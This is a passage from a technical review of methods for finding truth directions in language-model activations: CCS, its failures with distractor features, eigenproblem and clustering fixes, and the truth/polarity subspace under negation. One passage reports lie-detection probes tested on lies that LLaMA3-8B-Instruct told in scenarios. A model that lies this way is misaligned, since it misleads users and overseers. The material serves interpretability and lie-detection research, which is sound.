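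Burns and colleagues also used labels to balance their datasets, so that each answer was correct half the time. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can fail without this balance. The centring step is a likely reason. Suppose true statements have the coordinate +1 along the truth direction and false ones −1, and "Yes" is correct for 90% of the questions. The averages are then 0.8 for the "Yes" texts and −0.8 for the "No" texts. Centring subtracts these averages, which leaves the "Yes" and "No" texts at 0.2 and −0.2 when the answer is "Yes", and at −1.8 and 1.8 when it is "No". In nine pairs out of ten, the two texts are barely separated, so the probe can't be confident about them.

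### "Yes" as a word already read

In the experiments where the prompt ended with "Answer:", the probe read the model's activations before the model had given a verdict. In CCS, the text already includes "Yes" or "No", so the model is predicting what follows the answer, perhaps a full stop or a new question. The log-odds of "Yes" against "No" at that token would compare two unlikely continuations, so they are a poor candidate for what CCS finds.

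The log-odds explanation therefore needs restating in terms of the answer's probability given the question $q$, as measured by $\Lambda(q)$, the affirmation log-odds one token earlier, at the verdict position. A model that reads left to right has already computed $\Lambda(q)$ when it reaches "Yes" or "No", and its attention layers could carry the result forward. The activation at the answer might then encode how probable that answer was. Because the answer is the last word of the text, a difference in its probability is also a difference in the probability of the whole text, which CCS pairs can't separate from a verdict.

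A probe that scored each text by the log probability of its answer would have a very low CCS loss. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.98 and "No" 0.02, the two add up to 1 and the loss is 0.0004, whether or not "Yes" is correct. Centring would subtract the average log probability of each answer, so the difference between the two scores would be $\Lambda(q)$ minus its average over the dataset. Using this difference to choose an answer is almost the same as asking the model the question and shifting the threshold so that it gives each answer equally often. If this explanation is right, CCS should be about as accurate as the model's own answers after that shift.

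### Burns and colleagues' case against a mere readout of outputs

Burns and colleagues made this comparison on ten datasets covering review sentiment, text topics, inference, common sense and reading comprehension. They called the shifted answers "calibrated zero-shot" because the model sees no worked examples. The supervised probe in the table is a logistic regression trained with labels, which shows how much truth-related information a linear probe could have found.

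| Model | Calibrated answers (%) | CCS (%) | Supervised probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The averages leave out a sixth model, T0, because it was trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat the calibrated answers by 4 points on average, but well over half of that gain came from T5. The gain was only 1.7 points on UnifiedQA, the most accurate of the five models. CCS was right on 61.7% of questions with GPT-J, the only model of the five built like current chat models.

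Burns and colleagues then tried to make the models answer badly by putting absurd questions and answers before each prompt, including one that gave the square root of a banana as 42. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

The details of this experiment weaken that evidence. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. For the result above, Burns and colleagues gave the encoder the question together with a proposed answer and ignored the decoder, so CCS used activations from a run in which the model didn't have to answer. When they used the decoder's activations instead, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as that of the model's answers. The answer-probability explanation predicts this drop, since the decoder computes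 those probabilities.

The prefix also may not have misled the model as intended. Burns and colleagues found that prefixes with correct answers had much the same effect as those with incorrect ones, and they suggest that the prefix may have hurt accuracy simply because it was unusual. In the model's predictions for film reviews, the prefix had moved probability from "positive" and "negative" to irrelevant tokens, many of them numbers. The experiment therefore shows that CCS on the encoder can still work when the outputs are disrupted, but not that the model represents the truth internally while assigning more probability to a false answer.

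In T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS worked better on the middle layers than on the last ones, which are closest to the output. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that CCS reads the model's final choice of word, but a middle layer could hold an earlier form of a preference for that word.

The other result comes from DeBERTa, which learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Burns and colleagues gave it Amazon reviews with nothing hidden. They put the label before the review, in a sentence saying it expressed a positive or negative sentiment, and read the activation at the end of the review. There is no reason to expect the model's output at that token to concern the label. A classifier built from the output's scores for "positive" and "negative" was 71.6% accurate, while CCS reached 93.7%. CCS can therefore find information that is largely missing from the output at the same token.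 But training a model to fill in gaps should teach it to detect that "negative" fits badly with a glowing review, so the probe could still be tracking the label's probability in context. The test also covers only sentiment, the easiest of the tasks.

### Why other features fit the loss

Farquhar and colleagues challenged the assumption that few features besides truth satisfy the consistency property. Their first theorem applies to any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, such as whether a question contains the word "cat". A probe that gives $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$ has zero consistency loss and zero confidence loss, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. Its averaged prediction is $h(q)$, so in this example it classifies questions by whether they contain "cat", regardless of their correct answers.

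The second theorem starts from a trained probe and any other classifier $g$. If we replace both of the probe's probabilities with 1 minus themselves on every question where the two disagree, the probe gives the same answers as $g$ and its corrected loss doesn't change. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer and leaves the loss at 0.02. A low CCS loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth.

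Neither theorem shows that a linear probe can express these alternatives, or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and they tested whether a trained probe would find such alternatives in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They used film reviews followed by a statement that the sentiment was "positive" or "negative". They added the word "Banana" after half the reviews and "Shed" after the others, with both members of a pair ending in the same word.

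CCS gave different results when trained from different random starting points. Many of the probes identified "Banana" and "Shed" with 100% accuracy, while accuracy on the reviews' sentiment was about 50%, which is chance. Two standard methods found the added words more reliably: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means, which divides data into groups of nearby points. But when the task was to identify a text's topic, PCA and k-means still mostly recovered the correct answer from Chinchilla, and the added words had less effect on an instruction-tuned version of T5 throughout.

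To find "Banana", CCS needs a direction that scores high for "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed", and low for the other two combinations. A direction for the word "Banana" alone would give both members of a pair the same score, which violates consistency. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* how a direction for the combination could arise. If a model represents the combination of two features along a separate direction, centring doesn't remove it, because the combination has the same average in both groups. Truth in these pairs is the same kind of combination, since it depends on whether "positive" or "negative" matches the review, so it can satisfy the loss no better than the "Banana" combination can.

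The banana experiment is a problem for both explanations of truth directions, because the probes that found the added word were tracking neither truth nor the log-odds of an answer. The word comes after the label, so it can't affect the label's probability in a left-to-right model like Chinchilla.

### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues next replaced the random words with a person's opinion. In the prompt, they described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then added that she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In the instruction-tuned T5, they had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similar effect.

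CCS may have found a representation of Alice's beliefs, or, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probe may only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the final label. The answer-probability explanation also fits, because a prompt that presents Alice as an authority makes her answer a likely continuation, and a probe that tracked the model's most likely answer would match hers.

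A subtler version of the prompt showed Alice identifying the topics of other texts, without stating her opinion about the final one. She gave wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The final text ended with a proposed answer from Alice. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes trained on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, and the rest mostly gave the correct topic.

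These probes differed only in their random starting points, so the same activations must have contained linearly readable information about both the correct topic and the answer expected from Alice. This is better evidence for something beyond the answer's probability than most of the original results, because the prompt set the correct topic against the answer expected from Alice. But it comes from a single model. The instruction-tuned T5 didn't show the split, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce it in three other models, where CCS gave the correct topic with high accuracy.

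Farquhar and colleagues also found that, in prompts without a distraction, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally and avoid myths made unsupervised probes more accurate on questions that invite common misconceptions. Laurito and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B with a different set of claims. CCS averaged 66% with the plain prompt, 73% with the instructions, and 76% when the prompt attributed the instructions to a Professor Smith. A supervised probe scored 81% with all three prompts, so truth was equally readable each time, and the instructions seem to have made it more prominent relative to other features.

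### How special the CCS direction is

Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier tests in which CCS produced many different probes with low loss and high accuracy, which may be evidence that it hasn't found a single place where a model stores truth. In those tests, CCS was rerun on UnifiedQA twenty times, with each new probe forced to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 92% to 91% at the first step. On some easy datasets, even untrained probes with random weights averaged 75%, partly because choosing whichever sign scores better guarantees at least 50%, so 50% is too low a baseline for judging CCS.

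Twenty perpendicular directions can all reflect the same distinction between true and false texts, because many different planes can pass between two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of coordinates. Removing the difference between the two cluster averages reduced both CCS and supervised probes to roughly chance accuracy, as expected from the result about erasing concepts. Removing only the direction CCS finds leaves most of the information in place, so CCS is a poor way to choose a direction for removing truth from a model.

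The same tests added words after the answer. In GPT-J, following the answer with "That's right!" or with a request to mark it made CCS much less accurate at the last layer. A supervised probe still worked there, so the information was present but no longer stood out enough for CCS to find it. Eight layers earlier, the extra words reduced CCS's accuracy less. A plausible reason is that the last layer mostly serves to predict the next token, and the answer matters less to that prediction once other words have followed it.

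### What the contrast pairs contribute

Burns and colleagues also tried simpler methods that don't use the CCS loss. In one, they took the difference between the two centred activations of each pair and classified the pairs by the top principal component of these differences. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues use this result to support an earlier argument by others that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs and little from the consistency loss. In their own experiments, CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

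A short calculation shows why the two methods behave alike. Let $a$ and $b$ be the scores of the two members of a pair along some direction. Centring makes their averages zero, so the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b) = \mathbb{E}[a^2] + \mathbb{E}[b^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[ab]$$

PCA finds the direction that maximizes this expression. The first two terms grow when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence in CCS. The last term grows when the two scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA on contrast pairs therefore favors both properties without explicit reference to logic, as Laurito and colleagues and the research group EleutherAI point out.

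EleutherAI then varied the weight of each term. They used models fine-tuned to make errors in certain contexts, trained probes on easy questions in truthful contexts, and tested them on hard questions in untruthful ones. On average across all layers, the consistency term made the probes worse. The best settings omitted it and reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for an equal mix of variance and consistency and 0.63 for a supervised difference of averages. These differences are small, and EleutherAI considered the project largely unsuccessful, but the results don't support the idea that probes find truth because of negation consistency.

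### CCS as an eigenproblem

It was still unclear why CCS needs its confidence loss, which is meant to rule out the useless solution in which every probability is 0.5. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each loss in turn when testing CCS on Llama-2-7B. Removing the consistency loss lowered accuracy on statements about cities from 99% to 98%, while removing the confidence loss lowered it to 70%. Ruling out the useless solution by other means didn't restore the lost accuracy.

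The confidence loss favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. Without it, a probe could satisfy the consistency loss by using a direction along which the activations barely vary. Every score would then be close to zero and every probability close to 0.5, so the two probabilities in each pair would sum to about 1, as the consistency loss requires. But the confidence loss also favours any feature with high variance, whether or not the two members of a pair differ in it.

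Schouten and Bloem argue that a probe should instead look for *relative* consistency. The sum of a pair's scores should be small compared with the scores themselves. In one version of their method, the quantity to minimise, over all directions of length 1, is

$$\sum_i (a_i + b_i)^2 - \sum_i (a_i^2 + b_i^2) = 2\sum_i a_i b_i$$

A pair with scores of 3 and −2 contributes −12, and lower is better. Scores of 3 and 2 contribute +12. Scores of 0.1 and −0.1 contribute only −0.02, so a direction gains almost nothing from pairs whose scores are consistent only because they are small. This objective keeps PCA's reward for opposite signs but drops its reward for variance in itself.

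Minimising this sum requires no gradual training. If the rows of $X^+$ and $X^-$ are the centred activations of the two groups, the best direction $n$ solves

$$\big(X^{+\top}X^- + X^{-\top}X^+\big)\,n = \lambda n$$

for the most negative $\lambda$. This is an eigenproblem, a standard type of equation with an exact solution. It gives the same direction every time, along with a full set of perpendicular alternatives, and each $\lambda$ measures how strongly the pairs oppose each other along its direction. A second version, which uses the ratio of the variances instead of their difference, gave similar results.

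The table compares the first version with PCA and with 30 runs of CCS from different starting points.

| Dataset | Token read | CCS, worst to best (%) | PCA (%) | Eigenproblem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Full stop | 98–99 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | Full stop | 92–93 | 53 | 93 |
| EntailmentBank (inference) | Full stop | 48–94 | 86 | 89 |
| SNLI (inference) | Answer | 49–90 | 77 | 82 |
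| COPA (causes and effects) | Answer | 51–68 | 54 | 53 |

The reformulation removes CCS's dependence on random starting points. It also avoids PCA's failures at the full stop, where the direction of greatest variance was often unrelated to truth. It isn't more accurate than CCS at its best, and on COPA it does little better than guessing.

The extra directions proved useful on COPA, where each item gives an event and asks which of two options is the more likely cause or effect. Two values of $\lambda$ stood out in this dataset, compared with only one in the Amazon reviews. Schouten and Bloem looked at the texts with the most extreme scores along the first direction and found that it separated unpleasant options from pleasant ones, such as guests who went hungry from guests who were gracious. The second direction predicted the correct option with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best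 CCS run.

The eigenproblem shows that CCS had failed on COPA because the pairs differed in two ways. It doesn't identify which direction is truth, so Schouten and Bloem had to read examples and check accuracy against labels. They also used the method on pairs that vary in both truth and negation, and it separated the two.

### Removing distractions by clustering

Laurito and colleagues change the centring step to remove distracting features automatically, so that an experimenter doesn't have to identify them in advance. They first average the two activations of each pair. Because one text is true and the other false, truth should roughly cancel out, while features the two share, such as ending in "Banana", remain. They then group similar averages into clusters and centre the activations of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster.

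Within the "Banana" cluster, the combination of "positive" with "Banana" is the same for every positive text, so subtracting the cluster's average removes it. The sentiment of the reviews varies within the cluster, so it remains. In Mistral-7B, subtracting cluster averages raised the accuracy of CCS on reviews with random words from 53% to 77%, and that of PCA from 51% to 81%. On reviews with Alice's opinion, CCS rose from 56% to 77%, but PCA rose only from 68% to 69%. Supervised probes reached 94% on the reviews with random words and 85% on those with Alice's opinion.

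The improvement isn't evidence that the probe tracks a truth variable rather than the answer's probability. In the cluster where Alice calls the review positive, a model may give "positive" a high probability throughout, but a higher one after a good review than after a bad one. Centring within the cluster removes what the examples share and keeps the difference, so it would also improve a probe that tracked the answer's probability. Clustering also didn't reduce the effect of Professor Smith's instructions. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't distinguish what a model knows from what a character it simulates would know.

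Later unsupervised methods have run into the same problem with prominent features. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports tests on LIAR, a dataset of claims labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked for factual correctness, every method except ensembles of PCA probes produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. A feature can also be too obscure to find. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and its method did no better than guessing. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any feature can fit a consistency loss, but in practice whether a search finds a feature depends on how prominent it is in the model.

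### Truth or the answer's probability

A supervised probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it might find a truth direction only because it was trained on labels. CCS removes this doubt by showing that, on tasks such as judging sentiment, a direction that tracks the correct answer is prominent enough to find with almost no help from labels. Both the hidden-truth and log-odds explanations predict this result, because a model that usually gives the correct answer a higher probability will also have a prominent direction for its log-odds.

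With the absurd prefix, CCS on UnifiedQA's encoder was right 83.8% of the time, and the model's own answers were right 70.9% of the time. CCS was therefore right and the model wrong on at least 12.9% of the questions, or 44% of the model's errors. This means the probe can't have been tracking the answer probabilities that the prefix had disrupted. It could still have been tracking the answer UnifiedQA would give without the prefix, since the model's accuracy was then 80.4%. That is the if-asked version of the log-odds explanation, with a neutral question in place of the actual prompt.

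A better test would use questions on which the model confidently prefers a false answer, mixed with enough others that truth and preference are uncorrelated. If CCS followed the truth, the answer's probability couldn't explain the result. If it followed the model's preference, we would learn only that preference was more prominent than truth, because CCS can completely miss information that is linearly readable from the activations. When Farquhar and colleagues added random words to topic questions for the original T5, every unsupervised method scored around chance, but a supervised probe on the same activations could still solve the task.

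## Truth and negation: the two-dimensional subspace

Training on labels helps a supervised probe avoid some of the irrelevant features that mislead CCS, but a feature other than truth may still match the labels on every training statement. Negation exposes one such feature. Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value but leaves nearly all its words in place, so a probe that tracks truth should reverse its score.

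Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran this test on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Their probes were small neural networks instead of linear classifiers, following an earlier design by Azaria and Mitchell. They trained the probes on affirmative statements about subjects such as animals, chemical elements and inventions. Then they negated statements from two of the datasets, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

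| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Affirmative, other subjects | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | Affirmative, other subjects | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts | All affirmative sets and negated company statements | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | Affirmative, other subjects | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | Affirmative, other subjects | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
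| Negated companies | All affirmative sets and negated facts | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so a probe whose output didn't depend on the facts would score about 50%. Five of the six probes trained without the negated sets scored below that, including one at 37%, so they were still responding to the facts but often gave the wrong answer because of the "not". Adding negations from the other dataset to the training data raised every accuracy above 50%, but none above 63%.

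Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in slightly more general settings. The training mixture may help explain why adding negations had so little effect. For the test on negated facts, they added 550 negations to about 16,000 affirmative statements. A probe could guess on every negation and lose less than two percentage points of training accuracy.

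### Two directions for four kinds of statement

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with a model in which true and false statements separate along two directions:

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $a$ is the activation at the end of a statement, and $\mu$ is the average activation of its dataset. The truth value $\tau$ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The polarity $p$ is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. Bürger and colleagues describe $t_G$ as a general truth direction that holds for a wide variety of statements, and $t_P$ as a direction whose link with truth depends on polarity.

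The product $\tau p$ has a simple meaning, which four statements about Paris make clear.

| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The product $\tau p$ is +1 whenever the statement about Paris mentions France. In general, $\tau p$ is the truth value of the base proposition, which is the statement without its "not". The name "polarity-sensitive" can therefore mislead, because $t_P$ represents whether Paris is in the named country rather than whether the sentence is negated.

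To see how a probe goes wrong, let $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, s)$, and subtract the dataset average from each activation. Affirmative statements are then at $\tau(1, s)$ and negated ones at $\tau(1, -s)$. A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements points along $(1, s)$, so it scores affirmative statements at $\tau(1 + s^2)$ and negated ones at $\tau(1 - s^2)$.

| Length of $t_P$ | True affirmative | False affirmative | True negated | False negated | Result on negated statements |
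|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −5 | −3 | 3 | Reversed |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | Chance |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | Correct |

The probe separates affirmative statements perfectly in all three cases, so its accuracy on them gives no warning of what will happen with negations. The outcome depends only on which vector is longer, and the two needn't be perpendicular, because

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

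Logistic regression also corrects for noise, so for a logistic probe the relevant lengths are relative to the noise in each direction.

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements fixes the problem. The average of $p$ is then zero, so $t_P$ cancels out and the difference between the true and false averages is $2t_G$. A few negations aren't enough for a mass-mean probe. If nine statements in ten are affirmative, the average of $p$ is 0.8 and the probe points along $t_G + 0.8\,t_P$. When $t_P$ has a length of 2, the probe still gives a true negated statement a score of −2.2.

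The two directions can also be computed directly from averages. Let $\delta_A$ be the average activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and $\delta_N$ the same difference for negated statements. The model implies that $\delta_A = 2(t_G + t_P)$ and $\delta_N = 2(t_G - t_P)$, so

$$t_G = \frac{\delta_A + \delta_N}{4}, \qquad t_P = \frac{\delta_A - \delta_N}{4}$$

Part of the two-dimensional picture is therefore true by construction. Any two difference vectors lie in a plane, so on a single topic the formula fits the group averages of any model, even one that encodes nothing about truth. Two findings are empirical: $t_G$ is well above zero, so one direction can separate true from false in both affirmative and negated statements, and the same plane works across many topics. Bürger and colleagues found such a plane in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B.

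The plane also leaves out polarity. Four groups of statements have three independent differences between their averages, one each for $\tau$, $p$ and $\tau p$. Bürger and colleagues' formula needs no term for $p$ because each of their datasets has a single polarity, and $\mu$ absorbs its effect. Schouten and Bloem applied their eigenproblem to Llama-2-7B, using pairs that varied in both truth and negation, and found separate directions for truth, the truth of the base proposition and polarity. They reached the same structure as Bürger and colleagues without fitting the formula above.

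### A classifier built on the general direction

Bürger and colleagues used this geometry to build a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It fits $t_G$ and $t_P$ to labelled statements of both polarities, discards $t_P$, and learns a direction for polarity itself. It then applies logistic regression to the activation's projections onto $t_G$ and the polarity direction. The polarity projection is useful because a new statement has no dataset average to subtract. Affirmative and negated statements may be centred at different points along $t_G$, and the classifier can use polarity to shift its threshold accordingly.

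The published version of Bürger and colleagues' paper reports 94% accuracy both on factual statements and on lies that a model told in more realistic situations. The exact figure for the lies is 93.8%, plus or minus 1.5, over 52 scenarios from another research group. With so few scenarios, misclassifying one more lowers accuracy by almost two percentage points. The labels also involved some judgment, since the first author sorted LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's replies into lies and honest replies by hand, according to the notes on the released code, sciai-lab's *Truth is Universal*.

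The lies help test whether the classifier tracks text probability. The model wrote these false statements itself, so their words must have been reasonably probable in context, and a classifier that tracked that probability would tend to call them true. The result is less informative about the if-asked log-odds, since the model might have given an honest verdict if asked a neutral question.

### How the balance changes from layer to layer

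Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer of each model (layer 12 for LLaMA3-8B). Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on the negated versions. From layer 4 to layer 10, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning the probes almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes began to rank negated statements correctly.

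They also measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations each direction explains. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 and $t_G$ only about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. After that, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, whose share declined. If explained variance is proportional to the square of a vector's length, $t_P$ was about twice as long as $t_G$ at layer 7, since $\sqrt{0.38/0.1} \approx 1.95$. Layers 7 and 12 therefore roughly match the first two rows of the worked example, and the later layers roughly match the third.

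Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes mainly capture surface features such as polarity, and that the model hasn't yet computed truth. The second claim seems mostly right. But these probes were trained only on affirmative statements, so they can't have learned to separate true from false by polarity. Distinguishing "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Australia" requires some knowledge of geography, even if only an association between two names. It is more accurate to say that by layer 7 the model has retrieved the fact but has barely begun to apply the "not".

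Their broader conclusion is that the plane appears at a transitional stage in the model's processing and isn't a universal property of truth directions. The measurements support this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two directions are equally strong at layer 12, so anyone who looked only there would see a balanced plane that doesn't exist at either end of the network. Bürger and colleagues may have seen this plane partly because they chose a layer with a large separation between classes relative to the spread within them, and both directions add to that separation.

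The two papers conflict less than this wording suggests. Bürger and colleagues call the plane universal because it appears in several models. Poulis and colleagues are describing layers within a model, and many models could pass through the same stage. The fractions add up to only about half of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and two thirds at layer 12, so these two directions don't capture all of it at either layer.

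Marks and Tegmark had already seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, using plots of the activations' main directions of variation instead of probes. In early layers, plain and negated city statements separated along opposite directions. Later the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. This is what the formula predicts if $t_P$ shrinks relative to $t_G$. When the two are perpendicular and $t_P$ is $s$ times as long, the cosine between the plain and negated directions is

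$$\cos(\delta_A, \delta_N) = \frac{1 - s^2}{1 + s^2}$$

It is −0.6 when $s = 2$, 0 when $s = 1$, and 0.6 when $s = 0.5$, so a gradual change in two lengths looks like a rotation.

Marks and Tegmark gave much the same explanation, using two features. One correlates with truth in both datasets, and the other correlates with truth in the plain statements but with falsehood in the negated ones. Their example of the second was "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. If only the association feature is prominent, true statements separate from false ones in opposite directions in the two datasets. If both features are prominent, the two directions are roughly perpendicular. They suggested that models shift from surface features towards more abstract ones in later layers and at larger sizes.

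A replication in a much smaller model fits this suggestion. Vicidomini wrote each fact in four forms, true and false, affirmative and negated, and tested Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 14, halfway through the network. A direction taken from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction reached 0.954. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415. If $t_P$ and $t_G$ were perpendicular, this means $t_P$ was still about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two were equally long by layer 12 of 32, so the small model seems to apply negation relatively later, although one comparison between two model families can't establish a trend.

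Vicidomini also recovered $t_P$ without telling the method which statements contained a negation. He took the differences between true and false versions of the same sentence, mixed the two polarities together, and found the direction along which the differences were largest. It had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and 0.157 with $t_G$. The formula explains why. If each difference is a column vector $d$ and the two polarities are equally common, then

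$$\sum d\,d^\top \;\propto\; t_G t_G^\top + t_P t_P^\top$$

When $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the leading direction is the longer of the two. In early layers, an unsupervised method that looks for the largest difference between paired statements may therefore return a direction that tracks the truth of the base proposition, even with both polarities in the data.

### Association in next-word prediction

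Computing association helps a model predict text, even after a "not". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied the conflict between association and negation with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They paired each prompt with a version without the "not" and compared the logits of two possible next words, one correct for each version.

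Across six models, the right word had the higher logit on 92% to 97% of the plain prompts but on only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. In at least 95% of cases, adding "not" shifted the difference between the two logits in the right direction, but the shift was often too small to give the right word the higher logit. For example, if "not" reduces the wrong word's lead from 4 to 1, the negation has had a large effect, but the model still gives the wrong answer.

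Zhou and colleagues traced much of the failure to attention in the middle-to-late layers, which promotes words associated with the negated concept. In these layers, they blocked attention from the last token to every other token except the first one, which carries no content. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69% with the best choice of starting layer. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they also found that the middle layers represent the negated phrase as a whole, so that "not gas" promotes words like "solid".

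The middle layers are also where $t_G$ overtakes $t_P$ in Poulis and colleagues' measurements, which suggests that both results reflect the same processing of "not". The two studies differ in the late layers, where $t_P$ fades at the full stop of a finished statement, but association returns in an unfinished sentence and often decides the next word. Continuing a sentence may require the association again, so a probe that works at the full stop in a late layer might still classify negations the wrong way round elsewhere in the text.

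Human readers show a similar pattern. *What BERT is not* (2019) describes a 1983 experiment on the N400, an electrical response in the brain that is stronger for unexpected words. The response was weaker for true endings in affirmative sentences, such as "A robin is a bird", and for false endings in negated sentences, such as "A robin is not a bird". It followed the truth of the base proposition, as $t_P$ does, although the people in such experiments presumably know that a robin is a bird.

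### Whether "true" and "false" are opposites

Because $\tau$ can only be +1 or −1, the formula places false statements exactly opposite true ones. This is unavoidable with two groups of equal size, since their averages always lie on opposite sides of the midpoint. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore added a third group of statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no basis for calling true or false.

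"The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models" trains three probes on each of 16 open models, using both affirmative and negated sentences. One probe separates true statements from the rest, another separates false statements, and the third separates statements that are neither. The method searches all of a statement's tokens for the informative ones instead of assuming that the signal is at the last token. The paper reports that the models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically, and that the "neither" statements produce a distinct third signal.

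Some of this asymmetry could come from the design. If the averages of the three groups formed an equilateral triangle, truth and falsehood would be symmetrical. But the direction from the average of the other two groups to the true group would meet the corresponding direction for the false group at 120 degrees, a cosine of −0.5, because each also points away from the "neither" group. Without that group, the cosine would be −1. So finding that the "true" and "false" directions aren't opposites doesn't by itself mean that the model computes truth and falsehood separately.

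The third signal is a more direct problem for a pure log-odds explanation. The log-odds of affirmation place every statement on a single line, where a claim about an invented city and a claim about a real city that the model is uncertain about could both land near the middle. A separate signal for invented cities means that the activations contain information beyond those log-odds. That information may only be that the names are unfamiliar, however, and a model could represent unfamiliarity alongside a tendency to output "True".

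### What a second direction means for the log-odds explanation

The logit difference between "True" and "False" supplies only one output direction, so it can't account for both $t_G$, which tracks the truth of the whole statement, and $t_P$, which tracks the truth of the base proposition. Explaining the plane using only word probabilities requires a second quantity.

Text probability is a natural candidate for $t_P$, because negation reverses its correlation with truth, as it would for anything that tracks the base proposition. We can estimate how much of it lies along each direction by applying the averaging formula to the correlations Marks and Tegmark measured in LLaMA-2-70B. When half of the statements are true, a correlation is half the distance between the true and false averages, in standard deviations. For cities, the part that behaves like $t_G$ is $(0.85 - 0.63)/2 = 0.11$, and the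 part that behaves like $t_P$ is $(0.85 + 0.63)/2 = 0.74$. For translations, the two parts are 0.03 and 0.92.

Fitting $t_G$ to both polarities therefore removes most, but not quite all, of the influence of text probability. The calculation doesn't show that $t_P$ represents text probability, because the association between Paris and France has the same signs. To test this, we could compare $t_P$ with the direction from the probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on likely and unlikely text, using a cosine weighted by the covariance of the activations. If the two were closely aligned, $t_P$ would probably represent text probability in general and not just links between facts.

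The general direction could still represent either a truth variable or the if-asked log-odds, because negation doesn't distinguish the two in a model that understands "not". The plane does rule out a simpler version of the log-odds explanation, in which every direction that separates true from false statements reflects the same preference for "True".

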